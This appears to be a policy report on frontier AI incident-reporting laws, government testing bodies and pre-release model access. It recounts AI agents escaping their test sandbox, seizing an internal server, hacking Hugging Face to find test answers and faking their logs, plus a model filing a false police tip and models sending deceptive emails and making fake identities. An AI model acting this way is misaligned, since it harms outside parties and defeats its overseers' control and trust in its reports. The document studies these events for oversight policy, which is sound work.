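Companies must also tell the office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or much sooner if someone is in imminent danger. California, New York and Illinois define such incidents identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm: a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or a theft or alteration of model weights that injures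 or kills someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, subject to further conditions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires almost the same framework and model reports as California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, an incident report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public-records law does not apply to these reports. California exempts its own in the same way, so the public may not learn what officials in either state are told.

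Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, although its framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since no leading developer will stay out of all three. That is probably right, and it weakens the complaint that companies face a patchwork of state rules. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and audit requirements.

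**The European Union** requires notice earlier, sometimes before training ends. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations in training. It must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, sets deadlines for these reports: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before its developer puts it on the market, so it is arguable whether the duties cover prototypes.

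**China** makes companies file before they launch. A developer tests its own service against a national standard, submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and gives officials an account to try the service. The standard lists 31 risks, and most concern the model's output: content that goes against "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of commercial or personal rights. This process is stricter than any American state's because the company needs approval, but it is mainly a check on speech. China also has the shortest reporting deadline of these governments. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had four hours to report a major cybersecurity incident, though that rule was not written for AI.

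### Who checks what they say

In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk and released it without those safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the charge. An outsider could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific promise, and a company that promised less would be harder to catch.

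California has no independent auditor to settle such a dispute, so the attorney general has to. Six months later the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

New York's legislators passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations that the industry strongly influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its requirement, and from January 2028 a large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety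 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. This is the most useful addition any state has made to California's law, but the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with weak rules could pass.

The penalties in Illinois are small. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while OpenAI's planned spending on compute for 2026 comes to about $1 million every eleven minutes. An EU fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover could cost a company with $20 billion in sales $600 million, enough to influence whether it delays a release.

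### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had warnings for about two months. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the notes and the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the server, so they shut it down and repaired the weaknesses they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

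Hugging Face detected the attack first. It told the FBI and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about a different part of the agents' activity set off an investigation at OpenAI, and on 20 July its staff found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, gives a less favourable version, alleging that by OpenAI's own account the company learned it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. In either version, OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked another company.

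The state laws probably did not require a report. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category on deception could have applied. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena note that the exclusion covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. In July they thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all, and they doubted that a hack with limited damage showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the law also requires.

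On 10 August an official from California's emergency office told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an investigation that found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That is fairly good evidence of deception, and the state did not have it when it answered. The question of catastrophic risk remains open, but the order of events is backwards, because a company has to know a great deal about an incident to tell whether the law requires a report, and the purpose of the report is to find those things out.

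The table shows when a report would have been due if the law had instead required one whenever agents escaped their test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt. The due date depends on which of OpenAI's discoveries started the reporting period.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff had found | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving notes and reaching the internet | 29 May | 10 June |
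| 27 June | Suspicious activity on the research network, traced to the hacking test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents in control of an internal server | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

If the reporting period had started on 20 July, neither deadline would have made any difference, because OpenAI published the next day. If it had started on 27 June, New York's deadline would have required a report eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's would have required one in the middle of the attack. The trigger matters more than the length of the deadline, although a shorter deadline helps considerably when the trigger is early.

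Someone who has to sign a statement to the state within three days has a strong reason to ask what the agents' notes mean. OpenAI says the significance of those notes was "not apparent to leaders" who handled incidents, and that with hindsight some early signs could have led to a quicker response. This effect inside the company is a better argument for reporting than the state's ability to act on a report. The emergency office in Sacramento has no power to halt a test and might not have understood what it was reading, so a report by itself would not have stopped the agents.

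Broad triggers may produce a manageable number of reports, although the usual objection is that they would overwhelm officials with trivial ones. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give details of them all. "Losing control" could cover some minor events, but a small office could read 80 reports. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies send a brief notice first and the details later, or combine less serious events into periodic reports.

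After the incident became public, OpenAI still decided how much outsiders could see. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. That period excluded the warnings in May. When a congressman asked for the agents' logs, OpenAI referred him to its published reports, and a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office called the reply "insufficient". Hugging Face had a clearer duty to disclose the incident than OpenAI, whose agents had hacked it, because Hugging Face was the victim of the breach and was in a state with a data-breach law.

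Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and those did not trigger California's law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Either the companies had known and kept quiet, or they had not looked until OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to, and both possibilities weaken the case for voluntary reporting.

### The false police tip

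Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, and nothing came of it. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". On 9 October Anthropic published an investigation into this and other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. The company said it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

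No state law would have required a report in this case, because a false tip that the police ignore injures nobody. Haiku was also the smallest model in Anthropic's range, and may well have used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A threshold meant to identify the most capable models is a poor way to predict which models will send false tips to the police.

A shorter deadline would have helped less here than in OpenAI's case. The deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, so a limit of 72 hours or 15 days could have shortened only the time between Anthropic noticing the tip and telling someone. The rest of the delay came from poor monitoring, and a company that monitors poorly will have less to report than a careful one. A minimum duty to record and review what AI agents do on the internet would address that better than any deadline. The report would also have gone to the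 wrong place, because the state laws require companies to report to a state office, and it was detectives in Philadelphia who needed the information.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from SB 1047 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, the state announced next steps towards mandatory standards. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened. OpenAI has already had its scandal, so it loses little by supporting rules that make its rivals disclose theirs, but the request is still sensible.

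### What the reports leave out

The quarterly summaries to California are the only regular American reports on models that a company uses but has not released. They are confidential, and developers write them to summarise "any assessment" they have made. Arnold and Llerena warn that unless the law sets a minimum standard for these assessments, companies benefit from investigating less. Capability triggers have the same weakness. Because the summaries are confidential, the public still learns about unreleased models when companies choose to talk about them. In August, for example, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026).

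The summaries may also go to officials who can do little about them. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, and Arnold and Llerena highlight the risk that important findings will sit unused in an Illinois agency while the federal government, which handles national security, never sees them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York could send confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

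These laws mostly do not cover research results. If a company finds a much cheaper way to train models, or a weakness in widely used encryption, it has no incident to report, because no model has escaped and nobody has been hurt. Its framework and model report would not necessarily mention the finding either. Yet a government would learn more about the next two years from a training method that cut costs tenfold than from most incident reports, and a company would be especially reluctant to disclose such a method to a state office in writing.

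California also lets companies withhold trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, provided they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Some of this is reasonable, since nobody should publish instructions for getting past a company's monitoring, but a published report can therefore look more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR saw evidence withheld from the public version and agreed that the risk was probably low. But its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards would have stopped them. The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker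 than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A reader of the public version could have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters because if the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that reassurance will not hold as they improve. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see the material and publish such an unflattering review. No American law required it to, and a company with worse evidence would have had less reason to agree.

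### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees can fill some of these gaps because they know about internal models, abandoned tests and redacted passages. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous way to report internally. Illinois's law also creates confidential channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

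*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments limited who qualifies for protection under California's law. The final version protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but a contractor would not, and an engineer who maintained the server on which OpenAI's agents left their notes might not. The danger also has to be "specific and substantial" and connected to a catastrophic risk, so an employee who saw the notes in May would have had to guess whether they were serious enough, and could have lost a very well-paid job by guessing wrong.

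The EU's protection is broader. Since August 2026 its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office also runs a channel for anonymous reports. But the directive protects only people who report breaches of EU law, so it may not protect someone who reports concerns about pre-release research that the Act exempts.

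Even a generous law works only if someone inside the company notices the problem and understands it. At OpenAI in May and June, several people had seen parts of what the agents were doing, and a protected channel might have let them raise their concerns with someone who could put the parts together. At Anthropic, apparently none of the staff noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police for most of the two months after it was sent, so they had nothing to report.

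## Hiring technical staff for government

Checking a developer's test report requires people who could have run the tests themselves. Such people are scarce, and frontier companies pay them several times what governments do. Even so, Britain has built a testing body with more than 100 technical staff in about three years. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has a much smaller one that lost two directors in four months.

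### What the work requires

Machine learning engineers do much of the work of testing a model. They connect it to tools, write the software that lets it work through long tasks, and try different set-ups until they find one that brings out its full ability. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI, notes that evaluators may then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly, tried every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty.

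A government body that tests frontier AI models needs cyber specialists to build imitation networks for the models to attack. It needs biologists to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, which programmers can't do, and statisticians to work out how many attempts a test needs. If a model fails at an attack 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and a real attacker can try far more than 20 times. The body also needs good security staff, because handling unreleased models and unpatched software flaws makes it an obvious target for spies. Lawyers are needed to negotiate what testers may see and publish.

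IFP expects most tests to last for years, which would let a testing body move engineers to other work after an initial burst of hiring. That looks optimistic, because a test stops measuring anything once every new model passes it. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute said in a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, that the team was continuously building more realistic networks for its cyber tests.

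### Ways to find the people

The simplest way for a government to gain technical expertise is to put experts on its payroll. IFP budgets $195,200 a year for each technical employee, which was the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Overheads bring the full cost to about $350,000. Hiring is slow, partly because of security checks. A top-secret clearance in the United States commonly takes more than six months, and developers can release several models in that time. Britain's job advertisement also requires clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the country for the past five years. That rules out many researchers, because the field is very international. Permanent employees don't work for a second employer, but they may still have conflicts of interest if they own shares in a former employer or hope to join another.

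Special pay scales make direct hiring easier without making it much faster. UK AISI adds a "technical allowance" to the normal civil service salary. The highest level advertised pays £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance. The government pays pension contributions of 28.97% on the base alone, so the allowance costs it about £20,000 a year less than an ordinary raise of the same size. American agencies have special scales for senior scientists, but in 2025 these stopped at about $226,000, only 16% above the ordinary maximum. A Senate bill would extend until 2035 NIST's separate authority to hire critical technical experts, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

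Secondment is quicker. A US agency can borrow staff from another agency, sometimes for free, and they may already have clearance. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, it can also borrow researchers from universities and some non-profits. IFP treats both as stopgaps that could not staff even a minimal CAISI. The Act does not cover employees of private companies, which is sensible because borrowed employees return to their employer and so could have a conflict of interest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that he wants experts to come for "tours of duty" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). These carry a milder conflict of interest, since a tester near the end of a tour may be hoping for a job at the company whose model they are testing.

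Governments can hire contractors without creating permanent posts, but a public tender can take months, and contractors take their knowledge with them when the contract ends. IFP proposes adding 10% to staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants. The EU AI Office has relied more heavily on contractors, and in 2025 it advertised about €9 million of work on testing for biological, cyber and other risks. Few organisations can do this work, and AI developers hire some of the same ones, so a contractor may be reluctant to embarrass a developer that is also its client.

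America's national laboratories already employ cleared experts on nuclear and biological weapons, so they are the quickest source of expertise on those subjects. An agency pays for the work it orders but doesn't have to build its own laboratory. However, the Energy Department, which owns most of the laboratories, also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This creates an institutional conflict of interest.

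Most of those laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, private organisations that run a public institution under a long contract and can pay more than the civil service. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new one for the Commerce Department, on the grounds that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the department needs. The new laboratory would be the slowest option to set up, and it would depend on a department whose main job is to promote American business for its funding.

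A government starting now would do best to hire a permanent core of technical staff on special pay and borrow biologists and weapons experts from laboratories that already employ them. A new research centre makes sense only if the legislature will fund it for many years.

### Staff, money and computers

The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute and its job advertisement, and the American figures come from IFP and Transformer. Dollar conversions use the rate of about $1.34 to the pound in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

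| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (October 2026) | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff (July 2026) |
| Annual budget | £66 million, about $89 million (June 2026) | About $15 million, including part of a loan (fiscal year 2026) |
| Technical pay | £65,000–£145,000, about $87,000–$195,000 (August 2026) | $195,200, IFP's planning figure (2025 pay scale) |
| Computing power | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing (June 2026) | About $5.7 million a year in IFP's plan for a fully funded centre (2026) |
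| Legal status | Part of the science department, with no power to demand models | Part of NIST, with no power to demand models |

CAISI's position is weaker than the table suggests. Congress gave it $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, and the rest of its money came from a loan that covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended in September. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put the centre's allocation at $10 million. At $350,000 per person, that would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computers or contracts.

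Several larger budgets have been proposed. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, before Mythos appeared. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a bill that would establish CAISI in law, and FedScoop reports that the bill includes $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. IFP's estimate is $84 million. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's share of government spending, but that comparison is not very useful, because testing a model costs the same whatever the size of the government.

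Britain is moving further ahead. In October the finance ministry announced another £120 million for UK AISI (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%.

The EU AI Office is harder to compare. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists who administer the whole AI Act. Unlike UK AISI, the office has no separate budget, and it hires on the EU's ordinary pay scales. It has the strongest legal position of the civilian bodies because the Act gives it binding powers.

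The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023. The center has no regulatory powers of its own, and its headcount, budget and computing power are secret. VandeHei writes that tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's compound, but that figure is little help in estimating how many of them can test an AI model.

### The gap with a frontier developer

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than 3,300 times CAISI's $15 million. The ratio exaggerates CAISI's disadvantage, because most of OpenAI's money goes on training models and serving customers, which a tester doesn't do. The gap in computing for tests alone is still very large. IFP's plan for a fully funded CAISI implies about $5.7 million a year for that computing, roughly what OpenAI will spend on compute every hour.

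The gap in pay is smaller but still large. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That is 7.7 times the $195,200 in IFP's plan, and it excludes cash salary. UK AISI's top salary is almost the same in dollars, so the ratio is about the same.

No government is likely to match AI companies' pay, but Britain's experience suggests that it may not have to. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. The institute advertises early access to models from several developers, freedom from product deadlines, chances to publish, and work with the prime minister's AI adviser. An OpenAI researcher is paid more but will not normally see Anthropic's unreleased models. Some people evidently consider that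 access worth a large pay cut, at least for a few years.

### What went wrong in the United States

CAISI could have offered much the same, but in April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been an Anthropic researcher, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A letter from Congressman Khanna (2026) cites press reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. NIST's director then took charge temporarily, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

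By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Being nearer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention, though ABC News also quotes critics who fear that politics will influence its findings. The same report mentions staff departures without giving a number.

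Despite this, Transformer's sources said in July that the tests were continuing, and the centre still had a reputation for some of the best technical talent in Washington. This was probably the administration's most damaging mistake with CAISI, but the damage is more likely to show in recruitment than in testing. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, and they have now seen a director lose the job in four days, apparently in part because of a former employer.

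The government's wider recruiting effort also started badly. The administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 with a target of about 1,000 technologists. By late May 2026 it had brought in ten, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. That is about 1% of the target, not counting people who had accepted an offer but not yet started. Executive Order 14409 then gave the government's personnel office 60 days to increase cyber hiring through the same programme.

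PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported on a hearing where Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how the government could recruit technologists after firing others in 2025. Other members raised the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees and a proposed $325 million cut to NIST. Subramanyam's question was fair, because people who give up a much larger salary for public service will at least want to know that the job will last.

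Britain has had smaller troubles. UK AISI had an interim director before Henry de Zoete took over. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then proposed a date when members were away.

### Testers who came from the companies

UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. In September she also became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

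Former employees of AI developers know where a developer is likely to cut corners, and a testing body that refused to hire them would be much worse at its job. But they may also have friends at the companies they test, own shares in them, or go on to work for them. Shares are a particular problem because a stake in a private company is hard to sell quickly.

The waiting period that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for former officials works badly with tours of duty. A two-year ban after a two-year tour means four years away from industry, and few researchers would accept that in such a fast-moving field. A better rule would bar testers from working on models made by any company that recently employed them or in which they own shares, and would require those exclusions to be published. There are five leading American developers, so someone who can't test OpenAI's models could still test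 those of the other four.

Gifts from companies can also create a conflict. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and has no role in judging the donors' products. But the same government runs UK AISI, and might be more reluctant to clash with a company that supplies so much of the lab's resources.

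### Sharing the work between countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, often with British help. The UK government announced that the British and Australian institutes will share research and may exchange staff under an agreement of May 2026. Britain also planned to publish best practice on evaluations at the institutes' July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

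Sharing evaluation work between governments saves scarce labour. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a small institute can use it and spend its money on specialists. Open-weight models are especially suitable for joint work because every institute can download them. In July UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Closed models are harder to share, since a developer that gives one government access to an unreleased model may not trust ten governments with it. Even UK AISI cannot count on access. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

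### Can only the NSA test the top models?

VandeHei wrote in Axios on 6 December that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models for dangers and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. If he is right, the government has little choice but to put a secretive agency in charge.

CAISI's more than 40 evaluations contradict the part about testing. NIST says developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has also tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. The NSA has no obvious advantage in that subject or in biology.

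UK AISI can't strictly disprove the claim because it is not a federal agency, but it does show that a civilian body can do the work with a little over 100 technical staff. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none, according to Transformer. This is the best evidence on VandeHei's side, but it isn't conclusive, because some of CAISI's results may be classified, and Charnock and colleagues credit both CAISI and UK AISI with helping the two companies strengthen their defences.

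VandeHei is closer to the truth on encryption, since no civilian agency is nearly as strong as the NSA in code-breaking. But NIST publishes the encryption standards that most civilian systems use, so it would have a large part in any repair. VandeHei himself reports that the companies took their findings to CAISI as well as the NSA.

The claim is wrong about skill in testing models and largely right about code-breaking. It may also be right about staff numbers, because CAISI is tiny, but Congress and the administration chose to keep it that way. For the price of one fighter aircraft a year, they could have a second agency that could do most of this work and publish its results.

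### How to judge a testing body from outside

Developers' technical reports are a good place to start when judging a tester's skill. A tester credited with finding a specific flaw, which the company then fixed, has shown some skill. General thanks for "valuable collaboration" show only that the two sides get on. A company can leave out an embarrassing result, so an absence of credits is weaker evidence than a list of them.

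A competent body also publishes enough of its methods for others to repeat the work. UK AISI does well here, since outside researchers use its tools and would notice serious faults in them. CAISI became much harder to judge in June, when, according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports of that order in *CAISI Letter* (2026). The ban was not complete, since the joint paper on Kimi K3 appeared a month later, but that paper concerned a foreign model. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* recounts an earlier CAISI evaluation, also of a foreign model, which found China's DeepSeek behind on accuracy, security and cost. An American agency can publish such results without annoying anyone in Washington, so a critical report on a popular American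 model would be better evidence of independence.

Staffing figures are useful if they separate engineers and scientists from everyone else. IFP found between six and ten technical employees for each support employee at comparable organisations, including UK AISI and METR. It also helps to know how many of the people who built a body's tests last year still work there, because its headcount can stay steady even if everyone who understands the tests leaves.

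The hardest test of official testers comes after a model's release, when thousands of users look for the same weaknesses. Missing one weakness is little evidence of poor testing, because people invent new tricks all the time. But if outsiders repeatedly found dangerous abilities within days of a body clearing a model, it would be reasonable to stop trusting that body. Anyone can check an institute's record this way if it publishes its findings before or soon after a release, but only people with clearance can check the NSA's.

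## Getting access to models before release

Even skilled testers can reach the wrong conclusion if a developer gives them too little access. American and British testers get the access that developers agree to give them, though the White House may have pressured developers to agree to American testing. The European Union can legally demand access, but its power to do so is clearest once a model is on the market.

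### What each kind of access can show

The shallowest access is an account on the public service, which offers a model only after its release. If a tester gets a working cyberattack out of the model, the finding is important because other customers could do the same. A tester learns very little from a refusal, because the model may be unable to help, or its safeguards may have stopped it and another user may later find a way around them. The developer can also read the tester's questions, which is a problem for an agency that needs to keep them secret.

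Testers need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because the ordinary version may refuse tasks it is able to do. Testing this version shows roughly what a criminal could do with a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Testers also need the ordinary version to assess how hard a jailbreak would be to find.

UK AISI used this kind of access in July 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and key cyber safeguards switched off, which left the institute responsible for containing them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They sent deceptive emails and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute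 traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had targeted real people and organisations.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. A tester who can read the full text may find that the model treated the task as a likely test and deliberately underperformed, or that it passed by finding the answers instead of working them out. Either finding changes how the score should be interpreted. But the written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model reached its answer, and models may be getting harder to monitor even as they get safer (Mills 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

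A tester who has the weights can run the model on government computers, where the developer can't see the questions. The tester can also train the model further, which may remove refusals more thoroughly than any prompt and bring out abilities that ordinary testing misses. Testing with the weights gives the best estimate of what a foreign state could do with a stolen copy. Everyone has this level of access to an open-weight model. Developers of closed models have good reason to refuse such access, since nobody can recall a leaked copy.

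Even with the weights, a tester can't see what the company is training now, how its employees use the model or which worrying results they have already seen. Learning this takes internal documents and conversations with staff. METR could tell that Anthropic's monitoring was probably weaker than it looked only because it had seen examples that Anthropic kept from the public. A tester can also use documents to confirm whether the company released the same version it submitted.

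Deeper access creates more ways for a model to be stolen or leaked. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which Google supported. They propose a matrix for weighing kinds of access against their security risks and favour access that expires after a set time. The Congressional Research Service similarly worries that the government's own computers could attract attackers if they held sensitive details of many companies' models.

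### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed access agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier companies.

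CAISI partly filled the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to fit the Trump administration's instructions to CAISI. Meta still had no agreement, and in late June the White House publicly urged it to sign one (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. They also support testing in classified environments, which is necessary because some of the best test questions are secret. An expert on nuclear weapons, for example, can't type a classified design problem into a company's ordinary servers. CAISI finds such experts through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which draws on agencies across the government. NIST says taskforce members regularly give feedback on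 the evaluations, so CAISI doesn't have to employ its own weapons scientists.

A company that stopped sending models to CAISI would break an agreement but no statute. But the agreements are broader than the executive order that followed a month later, because they cover national security risks in general, including biological weapons.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency) to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework within 60 days. NIST, which runs CAISI, has only a consulting role.

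The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train a model to score just under the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that it also means developers may not know in advance whether their models will cross the threshold.

The NSA's director then decides whether a model is a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never see the evidence. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports a complaint from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, that a company can't refuse the label even if it declines to join the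 programme.

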